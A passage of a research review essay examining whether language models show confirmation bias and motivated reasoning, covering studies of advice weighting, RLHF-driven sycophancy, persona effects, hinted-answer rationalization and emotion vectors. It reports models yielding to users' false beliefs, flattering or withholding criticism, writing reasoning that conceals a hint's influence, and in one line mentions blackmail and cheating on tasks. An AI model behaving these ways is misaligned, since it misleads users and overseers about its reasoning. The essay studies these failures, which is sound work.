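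Advice at 50 percent accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 1. The weight a model gives such advice therefore can't explain a response to it, as in Thaler's test with uninformative messages. The response must come from something other than the stated evidence. The adviser's letter may have acted as an anchor, since it was the only answer in the prompt when the model's own was hidden. Or the model may have treated the advice as more accurate than stated, on the assumption that people don't report advice for no reason. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by telling the model that the letter came from a coin toss.

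Such a pull would also explain part of the difference between opposing and supporting advice, because a model at 0.8 confidence has more room to fall than to rise. Suppose any named option gets an extra 1.2 in log-odds, roughly the size of the pull at 50 percent accuracy, whether or not it matches the model's answer. With the 70 percent adviser, confidence would then change by 2.7 times the correct amount after opposing advice and 1.6 times after supporting advice. The observed figure for supporting advice was only 1.1, so Gemma probably did give more weight to opposing advice. Giving both kinds equal weight would not have been confirmation bias either.

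The two errors push in opposite directions when the model can see its earlier answer. After correcting for the boost from seeing that answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma still overweighted opposing advice by a factor of 2.0. The boost was large enough to hide this overweighting and leave the model slightly too confident in its first choice. Someone who saw only the final answers would see that the model usually keeps its view under criticism, and might conclude that it discounts contrary evidence.

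The researchers couldn't test whether seeing its earlier answer makes a model give more weight to supporting advice, because confidence was already above 0.9 in most of those cases. They leave open whether confirmation bias appears under other conditions. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o both favoured their visible answers and were too sensitive to disagreement. OpenAI's o1-preview also favoured its visible answers, but the researchers couldn't access its internal scores to check how it weighed advice. Post-training that rewards deference could explain the sensitivity to disagreement, and might also explain why models give in to users who push back.

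### Learning from chosen and unchosen options

An early Claude model made the opposite error with slot machines, learning too little from results that went against its choice. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, had Claude v1.3 choose repeatedly between two machines, with the earlier results listed in the prompt. To its choices they fitted an equation that psychologists use to describe learning in people:

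*new value = old value + learning rate × (payout − old value)*

Claude's estimated learning rate was 0.87 for payouts that were better than expected and 0.10 for payouts that were worse. If Claude valued a machine at 25 cents and it paid 50, the value would rise to about 47 cents. If the machine paid nothing, the value would fall only to 22.5 cents. People show the same asymmetry in this task, though less strongly.

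In another version, the prompt also said what the machine Claude hadn't chosen would have paid. For that machine the pattern reversed, and bad results changed Claude's estimate of its value more than good ones did. A model that simply favoured high payouts would have overweighted high payouts on both machines. Claude's behaviour fitted better with one learning rate for results that supported its choice and another for results that went against it, which is what confirmation bias would look like here.

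The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt said that someone else had played. In the same conversations, Claude's own plays still had rates of 0.35 for good results and 0.08 for bad ones. Similarly, Gemma favoured a visible answer only when the answer was its own.

Schubert and colleagues argue that the asymmetry may be rational. The task rewards choosing the better machine, not accurately estimating what each one pays. A player who overvalues the machine it is using will be less likely to abandon a good one after a few unlucky results. To test this, they trained small transformers from scratch to win as much as possible in similar games. Such training produces near-optimal strategies, and the fitted learning rates showed all three patterns: the asymmetry for chosen machines, its reversal for unchosen ones, and no asymmetry when someone else chose.

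This also weakens the evidence that Claude's beliefs were biased. If a nearly optimal player appears to ignore bad results, the equation may describe a good strategy for choosing rather than a distorted estimate of the payouts. A tendency to repeat the last choice could also make a player seem not to learn from losses, because the player would stay with a machine after losing. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could produce the pattern. Asking the model to estimate each machine's chance of paying out would test its beliefs more directly.

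### After a run of similar verdicts

People who use models to grade or moderate often put many items through one conversation, so each verdict follows earlier ones. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those earlier verdicts affect the next. Twelve models judged whether code was ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. They judged each item both in a fresh conversation and after 5 to 50 earlier judgments. Temkit supplied the earlier judgments, which were accurate, in lists that were 90 percent "yes", 90 percent "no" or evenly split.

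The most common verdict on an item changed in 15 percent of the comparisons. Five earlier judgments had about as much effect as fifty, whereas a model that was gradually accumulating evidence from the list would have moved further as the list grew. In two models that Temkit tested further, the position of five one-sided judgments in a long conversation made no difference.

The models moved toward the list's verdict by an average of 5.5 percentage points when the list leaned toward the item's true answer, and away from that verdict by 11.6 points when it leaned the other way. This looks like belief-consistent weighing, with the models accepting the list when it agreed with their own judgment and resisting it otherwise.

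Temkit's other figures suggest a simpler explanation, a general shift toward "yes". Temkit describes the overall shift as toward "no", but by the formula for the bias score, "yes" became more likely after every kind of list, by 11 points after mostly "no", 10 after an even split and 5 after mostly "yes". The examples agree with the formula. GPT-4.1 Nano always rejected a comment that began "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard" in a fresh conversation, but always accepted it after ten judgments that were mostly "no".

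A general drift toward "yes" could produce the split between agreeing and disagreeing lists. Temkit counted "yes" as the true answer for ambiguous items, which made it the true answer for two thirds of all items. On those items, any rise in "yes" answers counts as following a "yes" list and as resisting a "no" list, even if the direction of the list had no effect on the model.

The drift may come from comparison. The earlier items were clear cases, including code with obvious security holes and deep-fried sticks of butter, and a borderline item probably looks better after a series of terrible ones. "Yes" should then rise most after lists of rejected items and least after lists of approved ones, which is the order in Temkit's results. Temkit also replaced the judgments with fifty factual questions and answers in two models, and the shift fell from 30 points to 5 in GPT-4.1 Nano and from 45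 to 18 in Llama 3.2 3B. This fits the explanation, because a model can't usefully compare a piece of code with facts about capital cities. If comparison is the cause, the drift should be weaker when the rejected items are slightly flawed instead of terrible, even though the verdicts are the same.

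## Agreement with the user as approval-seeking or as updating

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that small classes raise test scores, and the user writes, "I don't think small classes help." If users who make such remarks are right 60 percent of the time, the remark should divide the odds by 1.5 and lower the probability to 0.73. A model that drops to 0.4 has overreacted, but the size of the drop doesn't show why. The model may have sought the user's approval, overrated the remark as evidence, or both. Approval-seeking would fit Herd's suggestion that sycophancy is the closest thing a model has to human motivation, while overrating the remark would be an ordinary error in weighing evidence.

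Models differ greatly in how much their replies shift toward the user's belief. In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varying how convinced the user seemed, and screened out prompts that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated the probability of the claim implied by each prompt and each reply. The score is the slope of the reply's log-odds on the prompt's, multiplied by 100. In August 2026 it was about 0 for Claude Fable 5 and 28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. With a score of 28, a reply that conveys a probability of 0.5 when the user is undecided would convey about 0.65 when the user is 90 percent sure.

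All 18 models scored higher when the user assigned a task that took the claim for granted than when the user discussed the claim. On these tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 19 and the highest-scoring flagship model scored 70. Botas and colleagues kept only tasks where the truth clearly mattered, so the models should have questioned the claim. But a model that writes a leaflet without questioning its premise may just be doing the task, without being persuaded or eager to please.

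### How preference training can reward agreement

The approval account starts with the people who compare pairs of answers during post-training. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that raters were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite this finding and work out how training could amplify such a preference. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

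Training favours answers that score well with a reward model, which predicts the raters' choices, but penalises moving too far from the original model. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, the result reduces to:

*log-odds of agreeing after training = log-odds before + pressure × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)*

The pressure is how heavily training weights reward against staying close to the original model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 60 percent of the time. The reward gap is the logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41. With a pressure of 5, a model that agreed with a false belief 30 percent of the time before training will agree 76 percent of the time afterwards. A model that started at 1 percent will reach only 7 percent, so training increases agreement most where the model was already unsure. The formula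 resembles the one for Thaler's test, where a wish adds to the log-odds regardless of the evidence.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took questions in which the user stated a mistaken belief and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. Preference training therefore pushed against agreement on most of these questions, but a model trained with reinforcement learning still agreed more often overall than it had before that training.

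These results identify a cause of sycophancy, but they don't show whether the model is seeking approval. *Institutional AI* (2026) makes the stronger claim that training gradually turns agreeableness into a "latent objective", but the formula holds whatever process produces the agreeing answers. Training could give a model something like a goal of winning approval, or teach it to give users' statements more weight as evidence. The raters may not be rewarding flattery, because a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer the answer that repeats it.

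### The same claim from different sources

If models agree with users only to please them, a claim should stop swaying them when someone else makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6. They took multiple-choice exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence supporting a plausible wrong option. They attributed the sentence to the user, a friend or stranger, a professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources, or a lookup tool.

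Every kind of source changed some answers. Credible sources such as professors and textbooks changed them much more often than the user did, and the user changed them more often than a friend or stranger. When the researchers stated a source's past accuracy as 20, 50 or 90 percent, the models followed the source more often when the figure was higher. In another test, the user and a credible source backed different wrong options. When models changed their answer, they chose the credible source's option more often than the user's, in many cases by a large margin.

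Following a wrong answer can be reasonable here. The questions come from MMLU-Pro, where most have ten options. If a source is right 90 percent of the time and spreads its errors evenly, its choice multiplies the odds of the named option against any other by 81. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own answer and 0.05 to the named option should then switch to the named option. Even a source that is right 20 percent of the time does better than guessing. The models therefore respond to reliability in the right direction, but we can't tell from these adoption rates whether they respond by the right amount.

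A user's backing can also make a claim less persuasive. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, gave four small open models a helpful passage after a wrong answer. They introduced it either as a reference note or as the user's view, with the words "I think". Every model corrected fewer answers when the passage came from the user. Qwen3-8B, for example, corrected 40 percent instead of 54 percent. Approval-seeking should have led to at least as many corrections with the user's version.

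Approval-seeking might explain why a user's opinion influences a model more than a friend's or stranger's does. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, measured a similar difference with probabilities. They asked a model for its posterior probability of a claim after some evidence, when the prompt contained no opinion, when a named person believed the claim, and when the user believed it. They count the shift caused by the named person as mainly a response to information, and the further shift caused by the user as sycophancy. The tasks were to predict how a negotiation or other conversation would end, and to judge whether an action was moral or whether behaviour was acceptable in a particular country. The table gives the average shifts in log-odds.

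| Model | From no opinion to a named person's | From a named person's to the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The user's extra effect was statistically significant in all six models, but its size varied widely. A shift of 1.16 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.76, while a shift of 0.07 raises it to 0.52. The estimate also depended on the method, and for the smallest Llama it fell to 0.35 when the researchers sampled five answers to each question. The comparison may miss some sycophancy, because mentioning only one person's opinion can suggest that the user shares it. On the other hand, a model might have some reason to trust a user more than a stranger known only by a first name.

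Atwell and colleagues also asked whether the user's opinion moved models away from Bayes' rule. They calculated the correct posterior from each model's own prior and its own estimates of how likely the evidence was. If the correct posterior is 0.70 and the user's opinion adds 0.05 to the model's answer, the error grows for a model that would have answered 0.80 and shrinks for one that would have answered 0.60. GPT-4o-mini's average error rose by 0.097 when its answer was already too high and the opinion pushed it further, and fell by 0.104 when the opinion pushed an answer that was too low toward the correct posterior. Atwell and colleagues describe the improvement as being right for the wrong reason.

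Much of this contrast is arithmetic, because the comparison includes only cases where the user's opinion pushed the answer upward, sorted by whether the answer was already too high. Across all cases, the error rose significantly only in the two Llama models. The posterior treated as correct also leaves out the user's opinion, so even a sensible response to that opinion counts as an error.

They then trained the smallest Llama on its own most consistent answers. After this, the model mostly no longer favoured the user, whose extra effect fell from 1.16 to 0.12. Part of that fall came from the model responding more to a named person, whose effect rose from about zero to 0.66.

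### Hiding the answer from the user

A model that agrees with users only to please them may answer differently when they won't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues tested this by telling models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief increased wrong answers by about the same amount in both conditions.

The models could have ignored this information, so the researchers checked that the models understood it and added a task that depended on it. In one version, writing "RELAY" earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while writing "SAFE" always earned 0.4, so the best choice depended on the audience. The researchers report that the models used the information when it mattered.

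This is good evidence that models do not pursue approval as a goal when answering factual questions. But both conditions stated that only correctness would affect the score, so a model that sought approval only to raise its score had no reason to do so in either condition. A third condition, in which the user sees the answer and rates it, would test that possibility. The models also had to reply with a single option letter, so they could not reason in the reply about who would read it.

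The result doesn't rule out preference training as the cause. If training rewarded a model for agreeing with "I believe the answer is B", the model could learn to follow such sentences wherever they appear. Telling it later that the user can't see the answer wouldn't undo the change to its weights. If rewards for pleasing users created the habit, preference training should increase the influence of "I believe" more than that of "my friend thinks". But the researchers tested only models that had already been through post-training.

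Another of their experiments is harder to explain as updating. They gave two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong option. Such a wish has a likelihood ratio of about 1, yet the models changed 58 to 83 percent of their correct answers. On the same two datasets, Qwen yielded to 74 percent of wishes but only 51 percent of stated beliefs.

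A model that says B when the user wishes the answer were B may be seeking approval, but it may also be obeying, since the wish is close to an instruction to say B. Telling Llama not to be overly agreeable cut its rate of yielding to users' wishes from 58 to 4 percent, but its rate of yielding to their beliefs only from 57 to 22 percent. This is consistent with the model treating the wish as a request and the belief as information.

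### Whether resisting users means resisting evidence

A model can score well on a sycophancy test by never changing its answers. To check for this, Shapira and colleagues gave each model a wrong claim about questions it had answered correctly, and a correct claim about an equal number it had answered incorrectly. When the claim came from the user, Claude Opus 5 adopted it 21 percent of the time, and Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When the claim came from a credible source, the rates were 27 and 98 percent.

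Opus looks much less sycophantic than Sonnet when only the user's claims are considered, but it also rejected nearly three quarters of the claims from credible sources, although half of all the claims were correct. Sonnet accepted too much from users but distinguished more sharply between them and credible sources. Its acceptance rates for the two differ by 2.6 in log-odds, compared with 0.3 for Opus.

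Opus may simply have been more confident in its answers, which would make any source less likely to change them. To control for such differences between models, the researchers altered one model at a time, using system prompts against sycophancy and, in the open models, changes to internal activations. The prompts mentioned only users, yet the models also became less likely to follow credible sources. The drop in following users and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

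Training can have the same side effect. Ma and colleagues trained models to keep correct answers when a user pushed back without evidence. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 33 percentage points less often on one set of fact-checking questions, but it also used a reference note to correct its mistakes 54 points less often. Training on both behaviours together improved both in nine of 16 model-dataset combinations, so the trade-off is common but can be avoided in some cases.

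Part of the problem may be that models have to answer too quickly. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had a user object to a model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When Qwen3-4B could write at most 96 tokens before its final answer, it abandoned 8 percent of its right answers and corrected 12 percent of its wrong ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 14 percent and corrected 43 percent. The objection raised its accuracy by 5.7 points at the higher limit but made little difference at the lower one.

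An objection like this helps overall only if a model's initial accuracy is below a break-even point:

*break-even accuracy = correction rate / (correction rate + abandonment rate)*

For Qwen3-4B with long replies, that is 43.2/(43.2 + 13.6), or 76 percent. The model had started at 66 percent, so it gained.

Lee also trained a classifier to predict from a model's activations which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if both came from a general readiness to change. With long replies, it didn't improve on predictions from the model's initial confidence alone. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad required single-letter answers, so their results may exaggerate the link between caving and useful updating. But Lee tested only models with up to 8 billion parameters. Also, an objection without evidence can prompt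 a model to recheck its answer, but it can't test how the model learns from a good source.

### Removing the weights behind sycophantic answers

Shapira and colleagues next tested whether deferring to users and learning from credible sources depend on the same weights. They started with 512 examples in which a model had abandoned a correct answer because of a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss, which is the negative log-probability of the model's answer:

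*change in loss ≈ −w × slope of the loss with respect to w*

A positive result means removing the weight should make the sycophantic answer less likely. They averaged the results over the examples to score each weight. To protect other abilities, they made the same calculation on ordinary questions and instructions, and excluded the weights whose removal would change those answers most in either direction. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights, about one in ten million, to zero. None of the examples involved a credible source.

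In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of new questions on which the user changed the model's answer fell from 57 to 38 percent. When the user objected after the model had answered, the share fell from 85 to 49 percent. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Scores on tests of reading, knowledge and coding mostly stayed within a few points of their original values, and the model could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in its prompt.

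Its responses to credible sources weakened too. The table shows how much a claim raised the log-odds of the answer it supported, before and after the removal.

| Claim | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source, wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User, right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
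| Reliable source, right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, useful corrections from reliable sources lost more than half their effect, while users' wrong claims lost only about a third. The result was better in Qwen, where the corrections lost a quarter of their effect and the wrong claims lost over 40 percent.

The researchers then repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights, 39 percent in Llama and 30 percent in Qwen were the same as before. When they reran the original selection with different examples of sycophancy, 85 percent matched in Llama and 70 percent in Qwen. Of the weights chosen for recalling facts without any added claim, about 1 percent matched. Sycophancy and updating from reliable sources therefore seem to share some weights, though far from all.

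The role of the shared weights is less clear. Many examples of both kinds name an option that the model then chooses, so a weight that makes a model repeat an option it has just read would score highly in both selections. Llama's results give this explanation some support, since removing the weights reduced the effect of naming an answer by 35 to 53 percent but the effect of merely doubting the model's answer by only 11 to 17 percent. Qwen showed no such difference. Testing the models with an irrelevant sentence that contains the option's letter, for example in a seat number, would help separate repetition from the use of evidence.

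Ma and colleagues also found that, on one dataset, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in giving in to pressure were among the 50 most involved in using evidence. But they compared both behaviours with a conversation that had no second message from the user, so neurons that respond to any follow-up would appear on both lists. They also found that the two behaviours shift a model's activations in similar directions. This is weaker evidence, because Lee found high similarity between directions of a related kind even after shuffling the labels.

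### Praise and moral judgments

Removing the 1,000 weights did little to reduce flattery. Llama's rate of positive feedback on users' mathematics, arguments and poems went from about 49 to 50 percent, and Qwen's rose from 42 to 48 percent. Both models still averaged more than 90 percent on tests of how often replies validate users, avoid directness or accept users' framing of a problem. Shapira and colleagues conclude that "sycophancy" may cover behaviours with different causes. If so, the audience test on exam questions reveals little about why models praise poor work.

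A model's moral judgments seem to depend on whom it is addressing. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used 200 posts from a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models first commented on the actions of "the narrator", then received the same post as a message from the user. When the post came from the user, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld 28 percent of its critical judgments and Llama-3.3-70B withheld 46 percent. Shifts in the other direction were much rarer.

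But the first prompt asked for an evaluation and the second contained only the post, so some models may have left out criticism because nobody had requested it. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in another comparison by showing a model the same user message with or without information about the user's recent mood. The information made Gemini 2.5 Flash 17 to 25 percentage points more sycophantic. A user's loneliness is not evidence that they behaved well, so updating is a poor explanation for the increase. Many of the replies became noncommittal instead of approving, which suggests that a model can withhold a critical judgment without changing it.

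## Assigned identities, hints and learned goals

Assigning a model an identity, such as the head of a teachers' union, gives it an interest of its own during the conversation, whereas a model that agrees with its user serves the user's interest. Researchers have used a task from research on people to test whether such an identity changes how a model interprets evidence.

### A table that is easy to misread

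*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* gives an example of the task. Crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75. Among cities without gun control, it rose in 107 and fell in 21. The table favours gun control, because crime rose in 75 percent of the cities with it and 84 percent of those without it. Gun control looks harmful at first glance because 223 is much larger than 75 or 107.

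For *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a table of this kind. The same numbers showed some participants whether a cream helped a skin rash and others whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. Swapping the column headings reversed the right answer. Overall, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer.

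Participants also took a nine-question numeracy test. High scorers did better on the skin cream problem whichever way the result went. On the gun ban problem, numeracy helped liberal Democrats mainly when the table showed that crime fell, and conservative Republicans mainly when it showed that crime rose, so the most numerate people were the most divided. Kahan and colleagues think that skilled readers accepted their first impression when it suited their side and worked out the percentages when it didn't. They suggest that people have a motive to do this because one person's opinion about gun control has almost no effect on crime, but holding the wrong opinion can lose them friends.

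*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the task with 2,355 Americans and five political topics. Numeracy helped people just as much with unwelcome tables as with welcome ones, so the most surprising part of the original result did not hold up. But people still read the table correctly 9.3 percentage points more often when the answer suited their politics. That gap was 8.1 points after the researchers adjusted for prior beliefs, and agreement with a prior belief added another 6.1. Both a political stake and a prior expectation therefore seem to matter in people. How much each contributes is uncertain, because if beliefs were measured imprecisely, the 8.1 points would include some of the effect of expectation.

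### Giving a model a political identity

A language model doesn't risk losing friends over its view on gun control, so a similar result in a model would need another explanation. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) gave eight models eight *personas*, descriptions of who the model should be, covering four political and demographic attributes. The models judged whether news headlines were true and interpreted numerical evidence, including evidence on gun control.

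Models assigned a persona were up to 9 percent worse at telling true headlines from false ones than models without one. Models with political personas were up to 90 percent more likely to interpret evidence on gun control correctly when the right answer suited the persona's politics. Typical effects were smaller than these maximums. Prompts designed to reduce the effects mostly failed.

The loss on headlines may have nothing to do with motives. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) found that asking a model to answer as a physically disabled person lowered its scores on reasoning tasks by 33 percent on average, compared with an able-bodied persona. Those tasks involved no position to defend, so a persona can evidently make a model less accurate just by evoking a stereotype.

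The gun-control result depends on the direction of the answer, so a general loss of accuracy can't explain it. But the result doesn't require biased weighing either. Suppose a model with an assigned persona reads 40 percent of unwelcome tables correctly. If it were 90 percent more likely to succeed on welcome tables, it would read 76 percent of those correctly. A model would get these scores if it gave its assigned party's usual answer 36 percent of the time without using the numbers, and read the table with 62.5 percent accuracy the rest of the time, on both kinds of table.

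An experimenter could check for this by showing the persona a table in which crime rose in the same share of cities with and without gun control, and allowing "no difference" as an answer. Such a table contains no evidence to overweight, so a partisan answer would have to come from the persona alone. The experimenter could also ask for the two percentages before the verdict. If the persona calculated them correctly but still gave the wrong verdict, the error would have occurred after it read the evidence.

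Even a real distortion might be part of the character the model is playing rather than a bias of its own. A model told to answer as a conservative may predict what a conservative would say, including that person's mistakes. The failure of the debiasing prompts fits this account, because people who try to be fair often stay biased and an accurate imitation would too, but it fits equally well with a bias the model can't control. A conservative persona would also both expect gun bans to fail and want them to, so separating the expectation from the wish would require a persona like the school treasurer.

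### Motivational cues without a persona

If models had motives of their own, the cues that bias people might also bias them without an assigned persona. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*. They repeated four studies of American political opinion, which had 8,558 participants in total, on ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba.

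In one of these studies, people read about an energy law and which party supported it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation later moved closer to their party's position, while expecting to justify their opinion of the law made no difference. In another study, people who read that the parties were sharply divided on an issue followed their party more closely and rated its arguments as stronger. Of the remaining two studies, one covered fracking and carbon nanotubes, and the other covered tax cuts and a student bill.

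Pate and colleagues checked whether the conditions that raised or lowered support in people did the same in models. They ranked the conditions by their effect in each group and found correlations between the rankings of −0.26 to 0.53 across models and studies, where 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. In the study of party division, the models matched the human result (a rise, a fall or no significant change) in only 17 to 54 percent of conditions.

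The models' opinions also followed their own ratings of the arguments less closely than people's did. In the study of party division, the rank correlation between ratings and opinions was 0.79 for people and between 0.38 and 0.77 for the models. In the study of tax cuts and the student bill, it was 0.90 for people and no more than 0.66 for any model. How highly these models rate an argument is partly separate from how much it persuades them, which is a reason not to infer biased updating from biased ratings.

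Many of the models often gave no opinion. Pate and colleagues excluded seven of the ten from at least one of their four comparisons because those models left too many questions unanswered, and they excluded Claude 4.5 Haiku from all four. For three models, the rate of missing answers in the energy study depended on the motivational cue. A cue could therefore affect whether a model answered without affecting the answers it did give.

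Together with the persona results, this suggests that the bias comes from the identity in the prompt. A model without a persona may have no party affiliation, unlike a person who expects to justify theirs. But the comparison is loose, because Dash and colleagues used different tasks and looked for a bias in one direction, whereas Pate and colleagues looked for a match with the whole human pattern. A model could be biased without matching that pattern. Pate and colleagues also gave some models demographic descriptions in the study of fracking and nanotubes, which changed the answers but did not make them follow the human pattern. An identity can therefore bias how a model reads a table about guns, but it doesn't reliably produce human-like reasoning.

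### Reasoning toward a hinted answer

A reasoning trace can look like an open comparison of the options even when something else determined the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer planted in the model's own earlier reply, or a formatting tag that marked one option as correct. The planted answer changed the models' choices most often, and the tag changed them least often.

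Mirtaheri and Belkin called an answer *motivated* if the model chose the hinted option when given the hint but a different option without it. They used a keyword search to exclude reasoning traces that mentioned the hint. In the remaining motivated cases, the model argued for the hinted option as though it had reached it independently.

They then trained *probes*, which are separate classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. One probe used the activations from just before the model began reasoning to predict whether its answer would be motivated. Given one motivated case and one other case, it ranked the motivated one higher 65 to 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano, which read the whole reasoning trace, on the narrower task of separating motivated answers from those that would have matched the hint anyway.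 A second probe, which used the activations at the end of the trace, did better than GPT-5-nano.

The early prediction doesn't establish that the model decides first and argues afterwards. Mirtaheri and Belkin had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so the prompt already determined the whole trace and the answer. The information needed to predict the answer was therefore available before the reasoning began, even if the reasoning affected the answer. The probe shows that a fairly simple classifier can extract some of this information early.

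The probes may also be detecting uncertainty, since a model's answer is easier to change when its initial confidence is low. Comparing the probes with that confidence, as Lee did with a similar classifier, would show whether they detect anything else.

They used another probe to try to recover which option the hint had named. On questions from a general knowledge test with an expert's hint, the probe in one layer of Qwen was right 99 percent of the time at the start of the trace, close to the chance rate of 25 percent in the middle, and 95 percent near the end. The model seems to draw on the hint again as it approaches an answer. Later tokens can still copy information from the hint in the prompt, so the dip doesn't mean that the model had lost the hint.

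A probe can find information in the activations that the model doesn't use, and Mirtaheri and Belkin leave open whether the features behind their predictions cause the behaviour. An experimenter could test this by changing those features and checking whether the answer changes, and could test whether the reasoning trace matters by replacing it with one the model wrote without the hint. Training can produce the same kind of argument without a hint. Howe and Carroll (2025) found in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* that models trained on reward wrote justifications for the conclusions their training had favoured.

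### What could play the part of an unwelcome feeling

Motivated avoidance requires more than an early leaning toward one answer. A model would need a counterpart of the unpleasant feeling that Herd described, in the form of an internal state that responds to unwelcome conclusions, even those to which the model assigns a high probability. This state would have to arise before the evidence affects the answer, and reducing it would have to make the model weigh the evidence more accurately.

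Interpretability researchers have found *emotion vectors* that might fill part of this role. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied the company's own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they subtracted the average across all emotions and removed patterns that appeared in emotionally neutral text.

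These vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. When a user mentioned taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed as the stated dose went from safe to dangerous, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The researchers measured this just before the model began its reply, so such a signal can arise early enough to affect an answer.

The vectors also affect the model's stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues asked it to choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, then ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some alternative would be chosen 77 percent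 of the time with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile".

This is good evidence that emotion-like representations can push a model toward or away from something. But Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors followed whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, and they found no lasting emotional state in the model's activity. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that a model can represent fear as belonging to a user or a fictional character. Steering the vector doesn't show whose fear it is, because a model uses such concepts to predict text about anyone. If a "dread" vector became active while a model read a class-size study in the treasurer's role, the model might only be representing how the treasurer would feel.

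Sofroniew and colleagues report effects on preferences and on behaviour such as blackmail, sycophancy and cheating on tasks. None of these effects is a measure of how much weight a model gives a piece of evidence. To measure that, an experimenter could give a model a study of known reliability whose conclusion is unwelcome given the model's role, and reduce the fear vector only while the model reads it. If avoidance had been lowering the study's weight, the model's log-odds should move further toward the study's conclusion than they do without the reduction. Repeating the test with an equally reliable but welcome study would show whether the vector affects every update or only unwelcome ones.

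Models don't seem to discount bad news in general. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tested how models revised their estimates of a patient's risk after evidence that the patient had worsened or improved by matched amounts. Strong evidence of worsening moved the estimates 19.65 percentage points further than strong evidence of improvement. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for how much room each estimate had to rise or fall.

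A model that avoided bad news would have shown the opposite result. However, the news was bad only for the patient, and a cautious doctor has reason to take signs of danger seriously. Two changes of the same size in a patient's record can also differ in how informative they are.

A claim that models lean toward good outcomes is less secure than it sounds. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models for the chance of success and, separately, the chance of failure in the same 60 situations. They report that 14 were optimistic and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic. Their score is:

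*score = estimated chance of success + estimated chance of failure − 100*

They treat a positive score as optimism, but an optimist should underestimate failure, which lowers the score. A model that gave success 70 percent and failure 15 percent would score −15 and count as a pessimist. The positive scores show that most of the models overestimated the probability of whichever outcome the question named, not that a wish for good outcomes tilts the estimates.

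### Evidence about the model's own future and maker

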